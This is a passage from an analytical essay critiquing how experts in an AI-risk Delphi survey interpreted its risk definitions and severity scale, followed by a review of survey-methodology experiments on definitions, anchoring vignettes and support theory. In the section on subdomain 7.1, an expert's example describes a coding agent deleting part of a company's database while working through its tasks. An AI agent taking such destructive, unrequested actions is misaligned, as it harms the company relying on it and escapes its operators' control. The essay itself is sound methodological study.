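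This is a sensible way to illustrate a range of views, but the number of excerpts doesn't show how common each view was. A view held by 40 experts and a view held by three could each get one excerpt. Selecting for clarity would also exclude muddled comments, where misreadings may be most common. The excerpts have no identifiers, so one person may have written several of them, and one passage about criminals' AI tools appears under three risks. Many experts may not have commented. An example of the November feedback for subdomain 7.1, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, contains 12 comments on the reasoning behind the severity ratings, though 125 people had declared expertise in that risk.

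The excerpts therefore show that at least one expert adopted a given reading, but not what share of the panel did, and the reading's effect on the published figures depends on that share. Suppose a reading raises an expert's probability of catastrophe by 50 points. The mean of a 66-person panel rises by less than one point if one expert adopts it, and by 10 points if a fifth of the panel does.

### Gross harm or net harm

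An expert on inequality and unemployment (subdomain 6.2) called the severity question "severely flawed". The expert gave the example of a million software engineers, each earning $100,000, who are out of work for a year. Their $100 billion loss counts as catastrophic on the scale, yet the expert thought this could happen in "benign or flourishing paths for the future". In a smaller example, 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 lose a year's work. Their $10 million loss counts as "substantial" harm, even if everyone else is enjoying plentiful digital art.

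These sums measure gross harm, which counts only the losses. Net harm would subtract what employers save on those salaries and customers save on software. The scale's column for financial loss doesn't specify which to use. Neither works well in every case, because almost any large economic change is catastrophic if raters count gross harm, and mass unemployment could count as negligible in net terms if profits rose enough.

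An expert on unequal performance across groups (subdomain 1.3) raised the same problem and a second one. When an AI system makes worse decisions about certain groups, some companies will lose money and others will gain. "Is that to be interpreted as a wash?" the expert asked. The second problem is what to compare AI with. Doctors estimate kidney function with a statistical formula, and some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then receive fewer transplants. The expert supposed that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But if the best alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance doesn't cover, some of them would have died anyway. An expert could therefore count all, some or none of these deaths, depending on the comparison.

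Other experts made the choice without discussing it. One predicted between 1 and 99 deaths from self-driving cars without subtracting the deaths that human drivers would have caused. Another came closer to calculating a net effect, reasoning that television and other mainstream sources already misinform the public so much that the additional harm from AI "actually has a ceiling".

A reader of the results noticed the problem too. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study on a forum, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not only AI. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, experts might be associating AI with risks that it had not increased.

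Experts would need an estimate of the harm without AI to separate the harm AI causes from the harm that would have happened anyway. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) makes this point about proposals to require safeguards once AI increases cybercrime by some amount, such as 10% or 100%. Nobody can apply such a rule without knowing how much damage cybercrime does today. In the Delphi study, one expert on cyberattacks counted the damage from all current attacks "that include AI", which would cover attacks that criminals could have carried out without it.

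### One event or a five-year total

Four excerpts, on discrimination, false information, cyberattacks and fraud, mention a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, which isn't in the severity scale. The writers probably got this figure by dividing the catastrophic threshold of $100 billion by the five years of the forecast. The excerpt on false information supports this inference, because it refers both to a "catastrophic $20B level" and to keeping losses below $100 billion in five years. The one on discrimination also mentions losses of $2 billion a year, which over five years would reach $10 billion, the top of the severe range. The four excerpts have a similar style, so one person may have written them all.

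Some experts added up losses from many separate incidents. Others seem to have thought about single events. One expert on fraud, for example, explained a 5% probability of severe harm by imagining a criminal manipulating someone with access to a power grid or a hospital.

Counting harm as a running total can turn many minor losses into a catastrophe, and it also rules out the lower levels of the scale. An expert on competitive dynamics gave no probability to minor harm, because a teenager had already died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and a single death puts the harm at "substantial" or above. An expert on the devaluation of human work gave no probability to negligible harm, because unemployed graduates had already lost more than $10,000. As a global total, "negligible" would mean less than $10,000 of damage worldwide in five years, which is nearly impossible for any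 of the more familiar risks. Experts who used this reading were in effect choosing from the top three or four levels. Saeri and colleagues report that the median scores for expected harm cluster around "substantial". Experts may sincerely predict that level of harm, but a cumulative reading would also push scores upward.

The scale's wording supports both readings. Some cells describe one event, such as a city-wide power outage or a privacy breach that affects up to 1,000 people. But the researchers seem to have had totals in mind for financial damage. They raised the catastrophic threshold partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, and an annual total would be a strange reason to change a threshold for single events.

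### The pilot and the gap in the scale

They made that change after a think-aloud pilot, in which six experts from AI research, policy and industry described their thoughts while completing the survey. This let researchers hear how the experts interpreted each question.

The catastrophic level for financial loss originally began at $10 billion, where the severe level ended. Pilot participants said this was too low relative to the other severity levels, and Saeri and colleagues noted that researchers on global catastrophic risks tend to start at $100 billion or more. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion no longer belonged to any level. The column for property damage has the same gap.

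The researchers knew about the gap but decided against adding a sixth level, which they thought would make the survey harder without adding much precision. They could have closed the gap without one by extending the severe level to $100 billion. Every loss would then have fit into a level, although the severe level would have covered a thousandfold range of losses instead of a hundredfold one.

At least one expert, the critic of the question on unemployment, asked which category to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. If two people were both certain of a $50 billion loss, one could round down and put all 100 points on "severe", while the other could round up and put all 100 on "catastrophic".

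A pilot with six people can find serious problems, but it will miss many of the less common ones. If one expert in ten would misread a text, the chance that at least one of six randomly chosen experts misreads it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Even then, the researchers would notice only if that expert said something aloud that revealed the misreading. Six people also can't include a specialist in each of 24 risks. The published account of the pilot mentions changes to the severity thresholds but none to the definitions of the risks.

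### Where one risk ends and another begins

An expert on dangerous capabilities (subdomain 7.2) argued that severe harm had already happened, because AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. This is a fair reading of 7.2, since its definition mentions weapons development and malicious human actors. But the researchers' rule places harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon in subdomain 4.2, on weapons and cyberattacks, which names lethal autonomous weapons as an example. If an expert on weapons also counts these casualties, the same harm raises the ratings of both risks.

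The supplement presents the categories as mutually exclusive, but Saeri and colleagues write in a footnote to the main text that 4.2 and 7.2 "overlap in practice", and that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The expert's comment on drones fits the footnote better than the supplement.

The comments on false information (subdomain 3.1) depart more clearly from the definition, which covers only inadvertent falsehoods. Both comments in the supplement on the severity of this risk are about deliberate deception. One expert counted scams, which have their own category. The other wrote that false information keeps fascist governments in power and that states therefore have no reason to prevent it. A third expert, rating the property sector's vulnerability to false information, mentioned fraudsters who had sold houses they didn't own.

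False information ranked fifth by mean severity, so it matters how many experts included fraud and propaganda in it. The excerpts are supposed to reflect common patterns, so these are less likely to be isolated cases. However, the researchers may have meant to illustrate a common doubt that anyone can prevent such harm, with the scams only an example.

Some experts stretched the categories further. The expert who predicted deaths from self-driving cars put them under "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", reasoning that the cars devalue a driver's attention. Another chose subdomain 7.6, which covers risks from interactions between many AI systems, as a top concern. But they described it as "ineffective alignment of AI with human values and goals", which is closer to 7.1. The expert also discussed interactions between AI systems, so it isn't clear which category they meant.

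### Causes counted as harms

One expert wrote that lack of transparency (subdomain 7.4) is not a serious risk "in itself", because other categories describe its consequences better, and gave it a low but nonzero chance of causing harm. Another wrote that opaque systems had already killed people, through plane crashes and wrong diagnoses. The two may well disagree about the crashes, but they also differ on whether opacity, which makes errors harder to find, is responsible for the deaths those errors cause.

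Experts could give very different ratings even if they agreed on the facts. Suppose two experts believe that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and that opacity would contribute to half of such catastrophes. An expert who counts every contribution would answer 5%, while one who counts only direct harm would answer about 0%.

The same question came up for multi-agent risks, which one expert called "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. An expert on governance failure (subdomain 6.5) took the opposite approach and gave a 40% probability of catastrophe, because failed governance is "a direct cause of other harms". These included racing between developers (subdomain 6.4) and, through it, the creation of powerful but dangerous AI systems (close to subdomain 7.2). Experts who reason this way can count a single disaster under all three subdomains. The panel's mean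 for governance failure was about 14%, but it is unclear how much of that is harm other panels also counted.

### Goals, vulnerability and cost

Subdomain 7.1 is called "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Several experts objected that AI systems have no goals of their own, or don't have them yet. One replied that this takes "goals" too literally, and gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while working through a list of tasks. Nobody intended the deletion, and the expert chose to call it a goal of the AI system even though AI systems don't form goals as people do.

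The definition supports the second expert's interpretation, since it begins with AI systems that "act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals or values", and a system can do that without any aims of its own. But the name suggests something narrower, and experts who read only the name would have had more reason to say the risk is remote.

The survey also asked how vulnerable different groups and economic sectors are to each risk. Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as a combination of exposure (contact with or dependence on AI systems) and sensitivity (how much harm would follow), but did not say how to combine the two. For attacks on AI systems, the typical expert rated users as highly vulnerable. One expert disagreed, taking the question to be about "the risk vector, not the harm to the user". This expert argued that users suffer the consequences, but attackers target developers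 and the companies that deploy AI. The name of this risk (subdomain 2.2) adds to the confusion because it includes the term "security vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in software. Another expert, commenting on unemployment, wrote out a definition of vulnerability and asked colleagues to adopt it.

Some experts may not have read the definitions of groups and sectors, which appeared in tooltips. One asked the researchers to add a group for people who are refused a loan or a job because of a biased AI system. The survey already had an "affected stakeholder" group, which the researchers meant to include people subject to AI decisions. However, the tooltip described this group as "entities indirectly affected by AI decisions", and someone who is refused a loan is directly affected.

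The sector "Accommodation, Food, and Other Services" is a similar case. Its tooltip lists civic, social and religious organizations as well as hotels and restaurants. Two comments, perhaps from one person, give this as a reason for a higher rating, and one cites a 2022 cyberattack on the Red Cross that exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. Saeri and colleagues report nearly universal agreement that the sector has low vulnerability, but many of the experts who agreed may have been thinking mainly of hotels.

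The one-sentence description of the pragmatic mitigations scenario used the term "cost-effective." An expert on overreliance called it the "troublesome term" and objected that nobody cuts costs on nuclear safety. Economists consider an expensive measure cost-effective if it prevents enough harm, but this expert seems to have taken the term to mean cheap. Two others wrote about "low-cost" controls or steps, although the scenario named no measures.

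Some experts imagined much stronger action. One attributed much of the reduction in the risk from misaligned AI to slower AI progress and rules that force companies to adopt basic security. Another listed mandatory tests before release and government oversight of computing power. An expert on power centralization assumed that the mitigations would "target safety, not competition", which excludes antitrust law. In the pilot, experts had seemed to take "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic measures for the near term. Everyone quoted here may have read the phrase that way, but they had different ideas of what is realistic.

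### The AI welfare ratings

Subdomain 7.5, "AI welfare and rights", caused so much difficulty that Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts of severity, vulnerability and responsibility. It concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as suffering. The severity scale had ten columns for harm to people, property and the natural world but none for harm to AI systems. The survey instructions were therefore to "use the Human/Civil Rights column and adjust for AI systems where appropriate".

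That adjustment seems hard to make. The column's catastrophic level involves the complete abolition of rights, or a human rights catastrophe that affects millions of people across continents. A company can run many copies of one AI model at once, so an expert would have to decide whether each copy counts as an individual and which human rights could apply to it.

The experts also disagreed about whose harm they were rating. One, who was more than 99.999% confident that "this risk as described is nothing", added that in the remaining cases AI systems might suffer many orders of magnitude more than all the animals in factory farms ever have. The scale can't express that view. If the expert gives a 0.0001% probability to catastrophe and the rest to negligible harm, the mean severity is

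0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × 5 = 1.000004

which is almost the lowest possible score, however terrible the unlikely outcome would be.

Another expert split the question into how likely people are to mistreat AI systems if the systems can suffer, and how likely people are to make harmful decisions based on a false belief in AI suffering if they can't. This expert thought current systems very probably have no welfare to protect, but that "stupid decisions" would almost certainly cause low and medium levels of harm to people. A third expert worried most about people trusting AI systems or becoming attached to them because they seem conscious, and said this would lead to many of the other risks. But a fourth named the neglect of AI welfare as a top concern and called it a possible "moral catastrophe".

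These experts were rating at least two different risks, and a policy that reduces one could increase the other. Legal rights for AI systems, for example, might prevent suffering if the systems are sentient, but would be a serious mistake if they aren't. Experts also disagreed about whether the responsibility ratings were about harm to AI systems or harm to people.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the low ratings for AI welfare don't mean experts consider it unimportant, because several experts' ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgement about the risk. They published the results in the supplement, which seems right. But they also state that all 24 risks, including AI welfare, have at least a 5% probability of catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations. By their own account, that statement is sound only for the other 23 risks.

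### Whether later rounds corrected misreadings

Saeri and colleagues expected the later rounds to clear up misunderstood definitions, and some experts revised their answers. One raised their severity rating for competitive dynamics after reading comments that attributed severe harms to the race between developers. Another credited colleagues with clarifying that AI pollutes the information ecosystem mainly through the companies that deploy it, and rated those companies primarily responsible.

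These experts changed their minds, but they may not have been correcting a misreading. The first may have moved towards attributing to competitive dynamics all the harm they lead to. If other experts did the same, the panel's ratings would converge even though nobody had established that the definition requires this reading.

In other cases the confusion persisted after the feedback. The expert who asked about absolute harm and the kidney formula was responding to comments from two other experts, at least one of whom had raised the same issue, but the feedback didn't include an answer. The expert who thought users weren't exposed to attacks on AI systems had seen that the typical expert disagreed, but kept using a different meaning of "vulnerable". An expert on fraud continued to rate regulators as "minimally responsible" and accused colleagues of a category error, arguing that regulators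 are like judges, who aren't responsible for the crimes that come before them.

This isn't surprising, because experts read each other's comments, but the published procedure includes no step in which the researchers clarified or amended a definition between rounds. An expert who wanted to know whether "loss" meant gross or net loss could learn only what other experts assumed. The comments could also have spread misreadings. An expert who saw someone confidently refer to the catastrophic level as $20 billion might have adopted that figure without checking the scale.

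All the comments on ratings in the supplement date from the second and third rounds, so a misreading that an expert corrected in October probably wouldn't appear in them. The excerpts therefore show that the later rounds didn't remove every misunderstanding, but not how many they did remove.

Experts still disagreed considerably about the probability of catastrophe after three rounds. Saeri and colleagues name AI welfare, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization among the risks with more disagreement. They attribute the disagreement to a lack of historical data, which must be part of the explanation. But in their comments on the first three risks, experts also expressed conflicting views of what each category covers, and more data on past harms would not resolve those conflicts.

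## Experiments on giving survey respondents definitions

Survey researchers have tested the effect of definitions by giving them to some respondents and not to others, which the Delphi study did not do. Most of their questions were about ordinary things, such as jobs, furniture and food.

### When an interviewer can explain the question

Government surveys often have long definitions for ordinary words. In the Current Population Survey, which measures employment in the United States, a babysitter who works for several families is counted as having one job. In the survey behind the housing part of the consumer price index, a room with only a toilet isn't a half bathroom, because a half bathroom needs two fixtures. Under strict standardization, interviewers may not explain these definitions. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer repeats the question or replies "whatever it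 means to you".

Conrad and Schober, in *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, tested this rule in a laboratory experiment published more fully in 1997. Twenty-two professional interviewers conducted 43 telephone interviews, each with 12 questions from government surveys. Respondents answered about fictional people, using floor plans, receipts and job descriptions, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Half of the cases fitted the everyday meaning of the question, and the rest were complicated, such as a babysitter with several employers. Eleven interviewers never explained a term, while the other eleven could explain terms whenever they thought it would help.

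| Interviewer | Correct, everyday cases | Correct, complicated cases | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not explain terms | 97% | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| Could explain terms | 98% | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

Explanations made a very large difference where the everyday meaning of a term didn't give the right answer, but almost none elsewhere. By analogy, a definition of "false information" could change the rating of an expert who is thinking of election propaganda, but would do little for one who already has chatbots' mistakes in mind. A designer who tests a definition only on cases where the everyday meaning works would wrongly conclude that it is unnecessary.

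The researchers chose how many cases were complicated, so the experiment couldn't show how often such cases come up in real life. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) describes a study in which interviewers called 227 people at home and asked them ten questions about their housing and purchases, and again about a week later. In the first interview, the interviewer never explained anything. In the second, 109 randomly chosen respondents got an interviewer who could explain terms, and the other 118 didn't.

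Respondents changed 21.8% of their answers when the second interviewer could explain terms and 11.0% when the interviewer couldn't. Without explanations, 57% of the purchases they listed fitted the official definitions in both interviews, compared with 95% with explanations. One respondent first said that five people lived in the home, including a sister at college, but changed the answer to four after the second interviewer explained that students living elsewhere don't count.

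The researchers had no receipts or other records to confirm that the new answers were correct. They had also warned the people in the second group that official definitions might differ from their own, which may explain some of the effect. But these were pretested questions from large government surveys, and over 40% of the purchases people listed still didn't belong.

Some misunderstandings were predictable. When asked about purchases of telephones or accessories, many people included their phone bills, and many counted beer and wine as "whiskey or other liquors". One extra sentence could prevent most of these mistakes. The question about furniture was harder to fix, because people misunderstood 23 of the 26 parts of its definition. Among the AI risks, false information looks like it could be clarified with one extra sentence, because one word marks the boundary that people are likely to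 miss. Dangerous capabilities looks harder to clarify, as furniture was, because its definition lists eight abilities.

In *How Unclear Terms Affect Survey Data*, Fowler (1992) pretested seven questions from national health surveys and found at least one poorly defined term in each. Clarifying the terms changed the survey estimates significantly. Respondents' misreadings had not cancelled out, so a larger sample would not have removed the error.

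### Why people don't ask

In a transcribed sample of the telephone interviews, respondents asked for an explanation for only 6 of 165 questions. Nearly all the useful explanations came from interviewers who offered them without being asked.

Conrad, Couper and colleagues (2006), in *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys*, suggest that this is because people assume that someone who uses a common word expects them to understand it. The Current Population Survey asks how many hours people "usually" work, and defines "usually" as at least half the time, or the most frequent schedule in the past four or five months. Few respondents would suspect that the survey defines the word. "Loss" in the Delphi study's severity scale is similar, though a few experts noticed that it could mean a gross or a net loss.

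In *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker repeated the laboratory experiment with 66 new respondents and three intermediate methods. Some interviewers explained terms only on request, either from a script or in their own words. Others could also volunteer explanations but had to read them from the script. Across these and the earlier results, respondents answered more accurately when interviewers volunteered explanations. Whether interviewers used a script or their own words mattered much less. Accuracy in the complicated cases rose by about 7% for each extra minute of interview.

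A definition also had to cover the respondent's situation to help much. In 26 cases the interviewer read out only parts that were irrelevant to that situation, and respondents answered 10 of these (38%) correctly, not much better than the 27% they got right with no explanation.

### Definitions on a web page

An online survey like the Delphi study has no interviewer to notice when someone is confused. Conrad and Couper's team ran two experiments on whether people will look up definitions on their own. In the first, 2,871 people completed a web survey that asked how much they ate of four foods or nutrients, and they could click on each term to see its definition. Only 13.8% of those who answered these questions opened any definitions.

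Of the definitions people opened, 89% were for technical terms such as "polyunsaturated fatty acid". Few people looked up ordinary words such as "vegetables", which the survey defined to include French fries and potato chips. People mostly looked up words they knew they didn't understand, so they were more likely to misinterpret familiar words without noticing.

The second experiment, with 3,050 people, used only fairly ordinary terms and added a rollover, a definition that appears when the mouse pointer moves over a word. With rollovers, 36.5% of respondents opened at least one definition, compared with 8.9% when opening one took a single click and 6.5% when it took two. Some respondents also read a warning that surveys can use ordinary words in unexpected ways. The warning had no clear effect. Of those who read it, 18.1% opened a definition, compared with 16.8% of those who were only told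 how to open one.

Similar warnings worked much better in the laboratory. Conrad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people clicked for a definition in 83% of ambiguous cases after a warning, and in 23% when the instructions only mentioned that definitions were available. In a laboratory study by Conrad, Schober and Coiner (2007), described in the online notes *Clarification features*, access to definitions raised accuracy in complicated cases from 41% to 68%, and describing the definitions as essential raised it to about 80%. People who come to a laboratory for a study probably take instructions more seriously than people filling in a survey at home.

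A definition can also change answers without making them more accurate. Six of the eight definitions in the second web experiment had two versions that led to different answers among people who used rollovers. One version for dairy products described what they are, while the other linked milk to diabetes and cancer. People who saw the second version were more inclined to say they consumed less dairy than they should, the opposite of what one would expect. Each group had only about 40 people, so this may not mean much, but a better understanding of "dairy products" would hardly explain the difference.

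### Definitions that are always visible

In *Increasing Respondents' Use of Definitions in Web Surveys*, Peytchev, Conrad and colleagues (2010) found that people read definitions more often when they were always on the screen, though Conrad and colleagues had suspected they wouldn't. According to *Clarification features*, the study had 2,481 respondents, and 60.7% used the definitions that were always visible, compared with 35.6% for rollovers. The length of the definitions made no difference. Practice questions designed to encourage people to use definitions made them use them less, perhaps by showing how much work it was. The researchers recommend displaying definitions with the question, at least in surveys with few questions.

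Where a definition is placed may also matter. In the first of three experiments in *Clarifying Survey Questions*, a dissertation by Redline, 913 people answered a web survey with eight questions modelled on those in US government surveys. The experiment found some evidence that people were more likely to ignore a clarification if it came after the question. Respondents seem to anticipate where a question ends and start answering.

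Survey respondents may not read all of a definition shown on screen. In *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, Spiegelman and Conrad (2025) estimated the time needed to read each page at 200 milliseconds per word and checked whether respondents had stayed that long. Their 1,014 respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who earned $1 for the survey. When the definition was a dense paragraph, respondents spent enough time to read it in 29% of cases. With short bullet points and key words in bold, the share was 65%. The bulleted versions were also shorter, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the layout.

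Attention to the dense paragraphs fell quickly. The share of respondents who spent enough time on them was 55% for the first question, 21% for the second and 17% for the twelfth. This result and the earlier finding that length doesn't matter don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. People may be as willing to glance at a long definition as a short one, but less likely to finish it.

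Definitions had a small effect on answers. People who saw a written definition gave answers about 0.11 standard deviations closer to the intended meaning than people who saw none. The best format, bullet points with a short recording in different words, produced a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. These averages include everyone who skipped the definition or whose situation it didn't affect.

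By these standards, the Delphi study displayed its risk definitions fairly well. They appeared on the screen before the question, so experts didn't have to open them. But the definitions were paragraphs of prose, and experts rated eight risks on average, so their attention could have faded.

The definitions of economic sectors and groups of people are a bigger concern, because they were in tooltips. Most of the category names also look ordinary, so experts had little reason to check what they covered. Experts' own ideas of the categories therefore probably affected the ratings of how vulnerable each sector is more than they affected the severity ratings.

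One easy improvement would be to put the most important part of the definition into the question. *Clarification features* describes a laboratory study by Lind, Schober and Conrad (2001) in which 48 people answered questions about housing and purchases. Adding the part of the definition that applied to their case raised accuracy from 42% to 85%, while adding an irrelevant part raised it only to 47%. In the Delphi study, the severity question for subdomain 3.1 could have specified false information that AI systems "inadvertently" generate or spread.

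### When only some people read the definition

A definition that only part of a panel reads can make ratings less comparable than no definition. Suppose all the panelists interpret a category the same way, but not as the designers intended. A definition then shifts the ratings of those who read it by 10 points and leaves the rest unchanged. The earlier formula for the variance between two interpretations of a risk also gives the variance between panelists who read the definition and those who don't.

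| Share who read the definition | Change in the mean | Variance between readers and non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 0 |
| 36%, as with rollovers | 3.6 points | 23 |
| 61%, as with visible text | 6.1 points | 24 |
| 100% | 10 points | 0 |

In this example, replacing a rollover with visible text moves the mean towards the intended meaning but doesn't reduce the spread. The spread falls only when a much higher share of respondents read the definition.

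The result depends on respondents already having the same idea of the category. That may be roughly true of a sector whose name suggests hotels and restaurants. For false information, some experts probably think of propaganda and others don't, so a definition could reduce the spread in their answers even if only some of them read it. To find out whether people share an idea of a category, a survey designer has to ask a few of them what they think its name means.

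### Words with fixed probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a similar problem with words for probability. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Readers have to remember these definitions or look them up in a table.

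Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked members of the public what probabilities they thought words such as "very likely" conveyed in sentences from an IPCC report. Some people saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of numerical definitions, and others saw the numbers next to the words in each sentence. People's interpretations tended towards the middle of the scale, so they read "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their interpretations were also related to their politics and beliefs about climate change.

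Putting numbers in the sentence brought people's interpretations closer to the official meanings and helped them distinguish between the terms, regardless of their political or environmental views. Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, covering 17 languages, in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014). Adding the numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages.

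Some of the drift towards the middle may come from carelessness. If the right answer is 95%, a careless reader can overshoot by at most 5 points but can undershoot by 95. But carelessness alone wouldn't explain why interpretations vary with people's politics. Including numbers in the sentence helps whether or not carelessness is the cause.

The labels on the Delphi study's severity scale also have official meanings that differ from ordinary usage. Most people would call an accident that kills 10,000 people a catastrophe, but if it does little other damage, it is only "severe" on the scale, because "catastrophic" starts at a million deaths. An expert who remembers the label but not the threshold could put too many points on the top level. The IPCC experiments suggest that printing the main thresholds next to each answer box would work better than relying on experts to consult a grid with 50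 cells. Printing thresholds for all ten kinds of harm would be awkward, but even the figures for deaths and money would help.

### Asking everyone to rate the same cases

Even if two experts read a definition the same way, they may use the rating scale differently. Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of cases that every respondent rates along with the real question. Because everyone rates the same cases, differences in those ratings show how people use the scale differently.

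King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. In their surveys, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, although only Mexico had competitive national elections. Respondents also rated fictional people with different amounts of political influence. When the researchers compared respondents' self-ratings with their ratings of the fictional people, Mexico ranked above China.

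The simplest version of the method needs no statistics. Suppose two experts rate, from 0 to 100, how serious AI-enabled cyberattacks will be and how serious two invented cases are. In case A, criminals use a cloned voice to steal $50 million from a bank. In case B, an AI-assisted attack shuts down hospital computers across a country, and 2,000 patients die.

| Expert | Case A | Case B | Cyberattacks by 2030 | Position |
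|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 60 | 50 | Between A and B |
| Second | 50 | 85 | 50 | Same as A |

Both experts rate cyberattacks at 50, but the first expects something considerably worse than the bank theft, while the second expects something equally serious. If the second expert had answered 75, both would have placed cyberattacks about two thirds of the way from case A to case B. The 25-point gap between their ratings would then have come mostly from differences in how they use the scale.

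The method assumes that each person applies the same standards to the invented cases as to the real question, and that everyone understands the cases in the same way. The second assumption could fail with experts. Someone who works on hospital security might assume that the attack in case B also causes months of delayed treatment, which the description doesn't mention. Specifying the number of deaths and the costs leaves less room for different interpretations than only naming a risk does, but it doesn't eliminate them.

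Vignettes would have been especially useful in the Delphi study because different panels rated different risks. If all 272 experts had assigned the same few cases to a severity level, the researchers could have checked whether, for example, misalignment specialists call a given disaster "catastrophic" more readily than discrimination specialists. By including a case with a $50 billion loss, the researchers could also have seen how experts handled the gap in the financial scale. Such vignettes can't correct the probabilities, because two experts who agree about what counts as a catastrophe may still have different standards for giving it a 10% probability.

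### Do the results apply to experts?

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, paid volunteers and online workers. None of the experiments compared specialists who were given definitions with specialists who weren't, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to the Delphi panel.

Experts who agree to three rounds of questions about their own field are probably more motivated than someone earning $1 on a website. They also understand more of the technical terms in a definition. But if people mainly look up words they don't recognize, experts will look up fewer. They may also have a professional meaning for a word that the public doesn't. For example, the expert on attacks against AI systems who kept using a security specialist's meaning of "vulnerable" had more reason than most people to think they already knew the word.

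Tourangeau and colleagues, in *Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors*, distinguish misalignment, where a person's idea of a concept differs from the survey's, from imperfect fit, where a case matches the concept only partly. A definition can correct misalignment if people read it and are willing to set their own meaning aside. It does less for imperfect fit. An expert on dangerous capabilities may know the definition word for word and still be unsure whether it covers a drone with simple image recognition. Experts may have trouble with imperfect fit more often than other people, because they know about more borderline cases.

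The people most comparable to expert raters may be those who answer official surveys on behalf of a business or farm, often about matters they deal with at work. In *Optimal Placement of Instructions and Definitions in Survey Questionnaires*, Ridolfo and Biagas used eye-tracking to study where to put definitions in such surveys, because respondents don't always read the whole question and are even less inclined to read the instructions. *Clarification features* notes that no studies have examined how often business respondents open definitions.

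The exact percentages from the web experiments shouldn't be applied to AI experts. Even if the share of experts who opened a tooltip were double that in the second web experiment, more than a quarter would still rely on the name alone. The finding that definitions matter most in complicated cases is more likely to apply to them, since an expert who already understands a term as intended doesn't need the definition. AI risks include many complicated cases, because one incident can involve a careless developer, a malicious user and a regulator that failed to act.

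## Experiments on how dividing a risk changes its probability

A definition can change an expert's answer even if the expert already understands the risk. It may list examples that the expert had forgotten or given little weight. The response format can also change the answer. For example, an expert may divide 100 points differently among five levels of harm than among three. Psychologists have studied both effects since the 1970s, sometimes with professionals as subjects.

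### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a car crash, a fall, drowning or any other accident" describe the same event, but the second may seem more likely. In the theory, each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

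P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each description. Unpacking A, which means replacing a general description with a list of its parts, can raise s(A).

Suppose an expert's support for "an AI-assisted attack kills more than a million people" is 1 and their support for "no such attack" is 9. The judged probability of an attack is 1/10, or 10%. If the expert had been thinking only of attacks on power grids and the survey mentions engineered viruses, support for an attack might rise to 1.5. The judged probability would then be 1.5/10.5, or about 14%, although the expert has learned nothing new.

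The theory predicts that judgements of two opposite outcomes will add up to 100%, because the two fractions have the same denominator. With three or more outcomes, the total can be higher. Suppose three outcomes each have a support of 1. Someone who judges the first compares it with "something else", which should have a support of 2 but may have only 1.5 because the other two outcomes aren't named. The judged probability is then 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. If three people each judged a different outcome this way, their answers would total 120%.

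### Mechanics and the missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to show the ways a system can fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when such a diagram leaves out causes. They asked people to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each cause. The full diagram had six named causes (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category for all other problems. Some people saw a shortened diagram with only three of the named causes. If people answered consistently, those who saw the shortened diagram would count the delays from the missing causes under "other".

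According to the figures in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), *Facts vs. Fears*, the probability assigned to "other" rose by less than half as much as consistency required. The last column below divides the actual rise by the required rise.

| Group and missing causes | "Other", full diagram | "Other", shortened diagram | Consistent answer | Share moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
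| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

People assigned the rest of the probability to the causes still shown. Mechanics who saw the shortened diagram attributed about 23% of failures to the fuel system, compared with 9.6% among those who saw the full one. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

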